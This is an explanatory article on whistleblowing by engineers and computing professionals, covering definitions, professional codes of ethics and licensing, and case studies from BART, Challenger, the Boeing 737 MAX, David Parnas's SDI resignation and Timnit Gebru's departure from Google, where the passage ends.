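# Whistleblowing by Engineers and Computing Professionals

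## What whistleblowing is and what engineers have promised

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or serious danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. Examples include an accountant who shows a regulator her employer's false invoices and a test engineer who reports that a train's brakes fail in the cold. Management researchers, lawyers and philosophers have studied whistleblowing. It is particularly important in engineering and computing because the people who build a system are usually the first to learn of its faults.

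"Whistleblower" was once an insult. In Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader recalled that people used it for "a snitch or a disgruntled employee". When Nader convened a conference of whistleblowers from companies, government and unions in 1971, critics called the participants "malcontents". By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, journalists were using the word with approval. Employers have more mixed feelings because a whistleblower may bring managers information they badly need but also challenges their right to decide, as Janet Near and Marcia Miceli described in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985).

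### Who reports, what, and to whom

Most researchers take their definition of whistleblowing from Near and Miceli. Under this definition, current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them.

A whistleblower, then, is an insider, which excludes a customer or an independent security researcher who finds a fault. A whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice. An engineer who has to persuade someone else to cancel an unsafe product can be a whistleblower, but a chief executive who cancels it is not. Whistleblowers can be anonymous, and they can be people whose job includes finding fault. Near and Miceli's example is a Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after reporting a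 contractor's prices for aircraft parts. By the same reasoning, a company's own safety testers can be whistleblowers.

To count as whistleblowing, an insider's report must concern something illegitimate. Near and Miceli took their sense of this word from the sociologist Max Weber, and it covers anything outside what the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation may do. What people accept can change. Some firms, for example, required their employees to buy the firm's products until employees stopped accepting the rule. Suggesting an improvement to a legitimate practice is not whistleblowing, however much the employee dislikes the practice.

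Engineers' warnings fit this part of the definition less well. A design can comply with every regulation and still be likely to kill someone, and the engineer and the manager may disagree about whether it is wrong to go ahead. This is why the start of this section uses the wider wording "wrongdoing or serious danger".

Scholars have argued most over who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Internal reports stay within the organisation, while external reports go to a regulator, lawmaker, journalist or the public. Some of the scholars whom Near and Miceli reviewed reserved the word for external reports. Others included internal reports that went beyond the immediate supervisor. A narrower definition in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* covers only the release of non-public information, outside normal channels, as a moral protest. Near and Miceli included both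 internal and external reports and left it to later studies to find out how much they differ. They reasoned that even a report up the chain of command can threaten the people in charge, because it shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing.

There is a practical case for the broad view as well, which is that the same person often does both. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, described Susan Ray, who reported a nurse colleague's treatment of disturbed patients inside a Canadian hospital. Ray got nowhere and took the complaint to the professional regulator in Ontario. It would be odd to say that Ray became a whistleblower only on the second attempt, with the same facts in hand. (Laws against retaliation have definitions of their own, and some reports that count here fall outside them.)

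Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process with four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrong and whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. The process can then repeat, because an employee whose internal report fails may report outside the organisation, and one who is punished may report that too.

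### Voice, leaks, refusal and resignation

Several other acts look like whistleblowing. Suppose a programmer at an insulin pump company discovers that a software update occasionally doubles a dose.

Voice means any attempt by an employee to raise a problem or suggestion at work, and whistleblowing is the riskiest kind. If the programmer mentions the fault at the weekly team meeting and the team fixes it, this is ordinary voice. If the team's manager instead decides to ship the update with the fault, the programmer moves towards whistleblowing by going over the manager's head to the company's safety board, or outside the company to the medical regulator.

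Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material of any kind, for any motive. A programmer who sends the pump's test results to a journalist is both leaking and whistleblowing, while one who sends a competitor the launch date is only leaking. A legally permitted report to a regulator is whistleblowing but not leaking.

The programmer might instead decline to work on the update on moral grounds, which is called conscientious refusal. This keeps the programmer from taking part in something they think is wrong, but a colleague may finish the work, and nobody with the power to stop the release has learned of the problem. Resignation in protest has the same limitation if the person leaves quietly. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and contrasted it with "voice". A programmer can combine the two by resigning and then telling the regulator why. This is still whistleblowing,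 since former members of an organization count.

De Maria also distinguishes whistleblowing from protest, which can likewise take place inside an organisation or in public. Employees who march against a widely reported military contract may be right, and may suffer for it, but they are objecting to a decision rather than disclosing information.

### Why engineers and programmers are a special case

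Engineers and computing professionals see things that outsiders cannot, such as a calculation that a manager set aside, the source code of a braking system, or a test result that never left the company. Nader makes this point about public works and military contracts, where he says engineers are the most likely to notice violations first. Cherri Pancake, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), made a similar point when she introduced the society's code of ethics, ACM (2018), calling computing professionals "the first line of defense against the misuse of technology".

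The same people also have bosses and deadlines. An engineer on a payroll has, in effect, one client, and can't lose it as safely as a doctor in private practice can lose a patient. *Ethics in the engineering profession* (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2023) gives some idea of the pressure through a survey of 1,594 engineers and technicians in the United Kingdom. Forty-four percent agreed that profitability sometimes came before fitness for purpose, and 35% that they had to take shortcuts they found unacceptable. Ninety-four percent held that engineers should report serious effects on safety whatever this does to their careers, yet 36% also agreed that being a team player in their organisation meant not raising concerns. More than half of the respondents were reached through professional bodies and companies that agreed to help, so the sample may lean towards engineers who already take an interest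 in ethics.

Unlike most other employees with inside knowledge, engineers belong to a profession whose societies have publicly promised, in writing, that their members will put the public's safety first.

### Three codes of ethics

According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code in 1912 that already dealt with disclosing dangers to the public. When the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) compared the codes of engineering societies, all but a handful had a statement on disclosing concerns to authorities, while only about half had one on discrimination or harassment.

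Three current American-based codes matter most here. NSPE speaks for licensed engineers in the United States and last revised its code in July 2019. The IEEE, an international society with its roots in electrical engineering, has a much shorter one, with revisions up to June 2020 in the copy kept by Idaho State University. The ACM adopted its code in June 2018. (Software engineers have a further code, ACM/IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society approved jointly.)

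| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | "Paramount" | "Paramount" | The public good is the "paramount consideration" |
| What calls for a report | Someone overrules the engineer's judgement and so endangers life or property | Factors that "might endanger the public or the environment" | "Any signs of system risks that might result in harm" |
| Who should receive it | Employer or client, and "such other authority as may be appropriate" | Unspecified | "Appropriate parties"; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing "may be necessary" |
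| Confidentiality | Consent needed unless law or the code authorises or requires disclosure; a separate clause has no exception | No clause | Exception for evidence of a breach of law, organisational rules or the code, and then only to appropriate authorities |
| Refusing work | Engineers must notify authorities and withdraw if an employer insists on plans that breach engineering standards | No clause on refusing dangerous work | The professional's own ethical judgement is the "final guide" |

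The codes share the principle but differ on when it applies. An NSPE engineer's specific duty to notify begins when somebody overrules the engineer's professional judgement, so the engineer must already have given one. IEEE members must act earlier, responding "promptly" to factors that might cause harm. But they have also promised to make realistic claims based on the available data, which is often poor when a warning is early. ACM members must also balance speed against certainty. They must report signs of risk, but their code also states that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

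The duties within a single code conflict most directly over confidentiality. If a manager at a chemical plant overrules an engineer's warning about a pressure valve, NSPE's rules of practice require the engineer to notify an appropriate authority. The engineer may reveal the facts needed to do so because the code requires the notification. A later clause, which contains no exception, forbids disclosing confidential information about an employer's "technical processes" without consent. Engineers must also serve each employer as "faithful agents or trustees". The sensible reading is that safety takes priority because the code calls it "paramount", but a company lawyer could still quote the later clause word for word.

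The ACM code has a less obvious gap. A member must report risks, but the exception to confidentiality covers only evidence of a violation, and a dangerous system may violate nothing. The code's clause on risk offers a way around this. It calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the developers must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. A company that ignores this has breached the code, so the exception covers evidence of the breach. The argument works, but it is a lot to expect a worried employee to work out. Members must also follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and they must accept responsibility if they do break it.

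The IEEE code has no confidentiality clause, so the code itself doesn't contain this conflict. In practice, the conflict is instead between the code and the member's employment contract. None of the three codes contains a test for how grave or how certain a danger must be before an engineer reports it outside the organization. Philosophers have tried to answer that question with explicit criteria.

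### Codes without licences

A professional code has legal force when a licence depends on following it. In the United States, state boards license engineers and can discipline them. According to training material from North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT (2026), a licensed engineer in that state whose judgement is overruled, with danger to the public, must notify the employer, the client and regulatory agencies of the possible consequences. An engineer who stays silent in that situation breaks the rules of the profession and can lose work as a result.

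Most software and AI work needs no licence. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers (NSPE, 2018), and NSPE later worked with the Texas board and two IEEE bodies to develop a dedicated examination. NCEES, the council that runs licensing examinations for American engineers, first offered it in 2013. The first five sittings drew a total of 81 candidates, and NCEES dropped the examination after April 2019. Software engineers can still qualify through the computer engineering examination, which Aaron Collins of IEEE-USA's licensure committee has encouraged them to take. Presumably, few people will study for a licence that their employer does not ask for. The problem extends beyond America and beyond software. The Royal Academy of Engineering cites an estimate that three million people in British engineering roles belong to no professional engineering body.

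That leaves the societies to enforce their own codes, and they have little power to do so. ACM's procedure applies only to members. The heaviest penalties are expulsion, which doesn't stop a programmer from working, and a ban on publishing in ACM journals and proceedings. The officers may decline any complaint, including one in which another organisation has a greater interest. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but "it didn't happen a lot".

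Engineers get no formal support for keeping their code of ethics and no punishment for breaking it, though the IEEE tried for a time to change that. In 1972 three of its members at BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, raised safety problems in the automatic train control, first with their supervisor and then with senior management. According to IEEE Spectrum, BART fired them for it. They sued, and in 1975 the IEEE's lawyers filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public. The parties settled out of court. In 1978 the IEEE set up a committee to discipline members and support those whose jobs were at risk for upholding the code, and in 1996 it opened an ethics hotline.

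The support did not last. *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, published in IEEE Spectrum by a group of members who want the support restored, dates the end of the hotline to 1997–98 and a formal bar on supporting members to 2005. The members complain that the board never published its reasons, but they report the view of Wally Read, a former IEEE president, that the society "should not be involved in employer-employee ethical disputes". IEEE's current policy is consistent with Read's view. Under that policy, its reporting line takes only reports about IEEE's own activities, and members with a concern about their employer should find their own lawyer or consult the employer.

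AI has revived calls for licensing. NSPE wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that Emma Logan, deputy president of Britain's chartered institute for IT, argued in September 2026 that the field must professionalise. The next month, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) described a Fordham law professor's proposal for a code that would help developers resist pressure for profit.

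The fullest version is Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which would require a licence to build commercial AI products and have engineers set and police their own standards. Sharma argues that AI engineers now build what profit-seeking companies tell them to, that governments lack the agility and expertise to fix this alone, and that lawsuits have mostly failed. A licence would move some control over design from the company to the engineer. Much depends on the licence being compulsory, since the software examination was optional and very few qualified people wanted to take it. If an engineer refused to build something, a compulsory licence would at least stop the company from bringing in an unlicensed replacement, although it would not by itself stop the company from firing the engineer.

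## How three engineering warnings were overruled

### The BART trains

The three engineers whom the IEEE backed in court worked on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco Bay whose trains were to run under automatic control at up to 80 miles an hour. BART hired a consortium of engineering firms to direct the project, and in 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract for the control system. BART also employed its own engineers to monitor the work.

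Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* traces what the three men did through more than 40 letters, memos and reports. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, doubted that anyone at BART or in the consortium could check Westinghouse's work. He told his superiors so in person and in five memos dating back to April 1969. In one report he predicted that once the system was fully running, a control failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. His managers made no significant response. Blankenzee, a programmer who began working with him in 1971, got vague replies and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained to his own managers that installation and testing were poorly supervised, with no more success.

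In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. This was still an internal report, since the board governed BART. Gordon Friedlander, who covered the railway for IEEE Spectrum, reports that Hjortsvang saw it as a last attempt to get management's attention and thought the worst thing Helix could do was go public. But Helix gave the story to the press. In February 1972 the board held an open meeting, where a consultant presented the engineers' criticisms and Westinghouse and the consortium defended their work. The board backed management by ten votes to two (eight to two in one account).

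BART's managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. At the start of March, they told the three engineers to resign or be fired. The engineers refused, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons. According to Hjortsvang, the general manager accused them of disloyalty. BART's managers declined to discuss the dismissals, citing possible or pending legal action.

BART began carrying passengers on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* traces the accident to a short circuit in a transistor, which corrupted a speed command so that the train sped up when it should have slowed down. Unger's account does not suggest that the engineers had predicted this fault, but they had rightly warned that nobody was checking the control system properly. A panel of engineers appointed by the California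 Senate found the system's engineering substandard, and one of its members told a Westinghouse vice-president that the design seemed not to have had "the attention of your top people". BART later began adding a $1.3 million backup to its train protection, although Westinghouse, according to IEEE Spectrum, still insisted that it was unnecessary.

The engineers got only limited help from their profession. Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers just before the board meeting. The society investigated, supported the three and sent a report to the state senate, which led to the legislature's own inquiry. The legislature's report described several instances of mismanagement but didn't mention the men whose warnings had led to the inquiry. Then some of the society's officers accused the local members who had investigated BART of breaking an ethics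 rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board dismissed the charge and commended the members, but the society soon withdrew from the affair, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium.

The three sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and a violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also said that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. In its brief, filed in January 1975, the IEEE took no position on these facts. It argued that engineers have an implied duty to the public. If the court agreed, an employer who dismissed an engineer for keeping to that duty would be breaking the contract.

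The court never ruled on the argument. Shortly after the IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, less than a tenth of the sum claimed. The engineers were short of money and unsure of winning, partly because they had falsely denied to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. They accepted and lost the chance to set a precedent, although lawyers have used the brief's reasoning in later cases. The three took between one and two years to re-establish their careers. Looking back, they felt they could not have justified doing anything else.

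### Challenger's O-rings

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, built each of the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters as a stack of steel segments. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison et al., 2002), co-written by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, compares the design to a tall coffee cup made by stacking several cups with their bottoms cut out. Coffee will leak from every joint unless something seals it. Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings as seals, one behind the other, with putty on the inside.

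At ignition, pressure from the burning fuel was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the steel parts, with the second ring as a backup. But a test in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the metal, so that the gap opened when it should have closed. The rubber had to follow the moving metal within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back. Boisjoly later compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If a ring sealed too late, hot gas could get past it ("blow-by") or burn some of the rubber away ("erosion").

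NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center had objected to the joint since 1977. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving it unchanged "unacceptable". Erosion first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and kept recurring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. This is a well-known example of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. By the end of 1982, Marshall had formally recognised that the second ring was not a reliable backup, yet both organisations kept relying on it.

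In January 1985 a shuttle flew after an unusually cold spell in Florida. Boisjoly writes in *Pre-Disaster Background* that he inspected the boosters afterwards and found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints, leaving long arcs of blackened grease. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F at launch. On a flight that spring, the first ring in the nozzle joint never sealed, and hot gas eroded the second.

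On 31 July Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team dedicated to the problem.

In August Lund announced the task force Boisjoly had requested, but by October Boisjoly was complaining that management was not supporting it. Another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report to his superior, Allan McDonald, with the word "HELP!" McDonald directed the booster motor project, and in December he asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although he noted that a full solution was some way off. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the case for closing it, later told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

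### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. The forecast for the planned launch time the next morning was about 26°F. McDonald, who was at the Kennedy Space Center for the launch, asked the engineers to prepare a recommendation and told them it should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

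The main teleconference began at 8.45 that evening, with 34 people at three sites. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed it from their testimony. Boisjoly presented the evidence from the cold flight of January 1985. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. When someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by, Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had had much more. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

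NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, argued that the data did not change the reasoning behind earlier flights. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Mulloy told the commission that the remark was taken out of context. He said he had meant that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

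Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly recounts in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that as soon as the line was on mute, the general manager, Jerry Mason, said softly that they had to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease on the table. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior executives decided to launch without giving the engineers a vote.

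The people involved gave different reasons for the reversal. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and that during the break he had realized a ring would still seal with a large piece cut out of it. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but this time had somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work, which it could not do. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "at the urging of Marshall" to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony is the most useful of these accounts because it explains how reversing the burden of proof made each gap in the engineers' data a reason to launch.

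When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he later could not remember the question.

McDonald had spent the break arguing with the NASA managers in Florida. NPR's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) tells the best-known part of his story, that he refused to sign the form approving the launch. "I just thought we were taking risks we shouldn't be taking," he said in 2016. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents. Kilminster signed the recommendation that night and faxed it to NASA. Mulloy and Hardy remembered McDonald asking Kilminster, just before the break, to consider that the second ring was in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support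 for launching. But Mulloy confirmed that McDonald raised further objections after the call. McDonald told the managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

Reinartz decided not to take the argument to the next level of NASA's management. Later that evening he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and two other senior officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that they would not have launched if they had known.

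Challenger took off at 11.38 the next morning and broke apart in flight, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the cause to a joint in the right-hand booster, where it identified "the destruction of the seals". Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned about these seals and about the cold, which made them less reliable.

### The argument about the charts

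Thiokol's engineers had sent NASA 13 charts to support their recommendation. In *Visual Explanations*, the statistician Edward Tufte blamed those charts for the failure to stop the launch. Some showed temperatures and others damage to the rings, but none plotted one against the other for every flight. Tufte drew the missing graph, with damage rising as temperature fell, and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* also says that his chart "would have saved the astronauts".

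The numbers behind this criticism are striking. On the night of the call, the managers compared only flights on which the rings had suffered damage. Those flights were spread across the range from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage or blow-by |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
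| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all fall among the seven with damage would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. (This overstates the case a little, since it uses a dividing line chosen after the results were known.)

Robison and colleagues reply that Tufte misjudged what the engineers knew and were arguing. The engineers did not have the launch temperatures for all the flights, though they had tried to get them. They were worried mainly about blow-by, while Tufte's graph combined it with erosion and other damage. The graph also mixed ring and air temperatures, which could be quite different. On the January 1985 flight, for example, the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F. Boisjoly co-wrote the reply and was defending his own conduct, but the missing temperatures matter regardless, because the engineers could not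 have plotted them.

Tufte was right that the comparison would have helped, because it would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight, which the engineers struggled to answer on the call. But NASA and Thiokol had a year after the cold flight to make that comparison, and neither did. The two organisations were more to blame for that than a few engineers preparing charts in an afternoon. Everyone on the call also understood that Thiokol's engineers did not want to launch below 53°F.

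Unclear wording weakened a separate warning on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its representative told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's managers thought they had advised against launching, but NASA's managers understood the statement as a reservation. The commission found the advice ambiguous but still criticised the launch decision. It also determined that the ice had not caused the accident.

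### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

Twelve days after the disaster, McDonald was at the back of a closed hearing when a NASA official told the commission that Thiokol had some concerns but approved the launch. McDonald stood up and said that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The investigation turned to the O-rings and the teleconference. Soon afterwards Boisjoly gave a commission member a packet of his memos.

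According to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, company lawyers had advised the witnesses to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Thiokol told Congress that it had cooperated fully and advised its employees to speak the truth. Boisjoly says the company then gradually excluded him. Thiokol gave him a title in the redesign of the joint, but other people presented his work to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. He later learned that a senior executive had ordered the company to keep him away from NASA. In May the same executive scolded him for airing the company's "dirty laundry". Some colleagues also thought the witnesses were damaging the company.

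Thiokol also demoted McDonald. When the two men told the commission about their new jobs, its chairman was visibly angry. Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts, and the company relented.

Accounts differ on how fully Thiokol restored McDonald's position. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) and NPR report that the company made him a vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. Boisjoly, writing while he was still receiving disability pay, called the restoration superficial. He said that McDonald had only got his old job back and was not leading the redesign, while people who had stayed silent were promoted. McDonald may well have gained the larger role later. He stayed at Thiokol until 2001, and the redesigned joints worked when shuttle flights resumed in 1988.

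Political pressure had protected McDonald's career, but Boisjoly's colleagues still did not want to work with him. In July 1986, about a month after testifying to a House committee, Boisjoly decided he could no longer bear the hostility and stopped going to work. Thiokol placed him on extended sick leave, then on two years of long-term disability at 60% of his salary. He later lectured on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*, and died in 2012.

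### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle at which air met the aircraft. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

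In *How to Become an Ethical Engineer*, Sukel describes how some analysts attribute the design to a "problem of many hands": the engineers worked in separate groups, so none of them could see that moving the engines might lead to a crash. Joseph Herkert, who has taught engineering ethics for more than 35 years, disagrees and thinks students should study the decisions that individual engineers faced. Two Boeing employees raised concerns about the aircraft, but neither is known to have warned about MCAS before the crashes.

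Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing assembled the 737. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers, late parts and schedule pressure were creating a safety risk, and he recommended stopping production until the factory caught up. He repeated this in person, but Boeing kept the line running, according to his testimony to a House committee in December 2019. He retired in August 2018 and, after the first crash, wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. Boeing said its senior managers had discussed his concerns in detail and taken appropriate steps, and that any link between the factory and the crashes was unfounded.

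Pierson warned about how Boeing built the aircraft, but the flaw in MCAS was in the design, so even a perfectly assembled 737 MAX would have had it. Investigators disagreed about whether the factory contributed to a sensor failure. Indonesian investigators traced the first faulty reading to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Ethiopian investigators attributed the second to an electrical fault dating from production, but the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

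Curtis Ewbank's concern was closer to the cause of the crashes. Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other data and so helps to detect a faulty sensor. Boeing already used it on the larger 787. After the second crash, Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint, which The Seattle Times reported on in October 2019. He wrote that managers had rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might require more pilot training. He acknowledged that nobody could say for certain whether the feature would have prevented the accidents, and wrote that he feared retaliation. Boeing said that it gave such complaints thorough consideration, but declined to discuss the substance of this one.

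Later events have given both men some support. In 2022 Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with an additional check on the sensor that had misled MCAS, a related safeguard to the one Ewbank wanted. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers at Pierson's old factory had not refitted four bolts. The safety board's 2025 investigation blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Poor factory conditions had therefore contributed to an accident, though not to the design flaw behind the two crashes. (John Barnett, another well-known Boeing whistleblower, had complained about a different aircraft, the 787.)

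The criminal case against Boeing concerned what the company had told regulators about MCAS, not either man's complaint. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and a judge dismissed it that November.

### Where each warning failed

At BART, the warning reached the board that governed the railway, the highest authority in the organisation. The board heard the criticisms in public, heard the contractors' defence and voted in favour of management. A better reporting channel would not have changed much. The board needed an independent engineering review, like the one the state senate commissioned only after the crash.

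Challenger's engineers won their argument at first, persuading their vice-president to recommend against the launch. Hardy had said that he would respect a refusal. The engineers lost when their customer objected and their own managers gave way. NASA's booster managers then treated the matter as settled and kept it from the officials in charge of the launch. Those officials later said that they would have stopped it. They said so with hindsight, but it suggests that one telephone call to Aldrich might have prevented the launch.

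Pierson, like the BART engineers, reached someone with the authority to act, who decided against stopping. Ewbank's idea was rejected much earlier, during the design, when it was one of many proposed features and would have cost money. By the time he made a formal complaint, both aircraft had crashed.

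## Warnings from computing professionals and AI researchers

After the Challenger disaster, salvage crews recovered pieces of the failed joint from the sea, and investigators could compare the damage with what Thiokol's engineers had feared. Warnings about software can rarely be checked so clearly. A faulty program shows no physical signs of damage, and it may run correctly for years before it receives an input that makes it fail. The harm may also be a slight effect on millions of people, visible only in statistics, or a disaster that has never happened before. In such cases, a manager can accept every fact in a warning and still reject it because they judge the risk differently.

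### David Parnas and missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), sensors would detect Soviet missiles in flight, and computers would direct space- and ground-based weapons at them. In 1985 the Pentagon office running SDI invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the system's computing, at $1,000 a day. Parnas had spent years on software for US Navy aircraft and had no objection to military work. But he resigned on 28 June, soon after joining, and sent with his resignation eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the software. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

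Parnas began with how software differs from other engineered products. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes, it will hold eleven, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. They cannot do this with software, because one wrong character can completely change what a program does, and success with one input is little evidence of success with the next. They also cannot test every case. A program that makes 40 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2<sup>40</sup> possible paths, about a trillion. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take 35 years. Planners expected SDI to need as many as ten million lines of code.

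Programmers usually release a program, wait for users to find its faults, and then repair them. Parnas argued that SDI ruled this out. The Soviet Union would design missiles and decoys to fool the system, so SDI's programmers could not know in advance what it had to recognise, and its computers would have to work while under attack. Only a nuclear war would test the system realistically, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas also considered remedies, including AI and mathematical proofs that a program is correct. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and in this case nobody could write a specification that they knew to be right.

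Parnas argued that even if the system happened to work, the United States could never trust it enough to give up its own missiles. He also argued that the Soviet Union would build more missiles because it couldn't rule out that the system worked.

The other panel members disagreed, reporting in December 1985 that the software was feasible if SDI's designers split the system into many loosely linked units, each simpler to write and test than one central program. Parnas was not persuaded, because no unit could be tested realistically either. In his 1987 essay "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility", he wrote that scientists he consulted had not disputed his technical conclusions but wanted the programme to continue because it would pay for research.

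The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the system, which left the argument unresolved. Parnas had relied on published computer science and revealed no secrets, so any expert could check his reasoning. But the Pentagon could also treat him as one expert outvoted by several others. He risked much less than the BART engineers had, because a university paid his salary.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

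Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, criticised her own employer's technology. In 2020 the two wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" covers the energy that training uses, the prejudices that models absorb from text on the internet, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent output for understanding. It draws on published research, not on Google's internal data.

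In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she wrote, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an internal mailing list an angry email about Google's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation and was ending her employment immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

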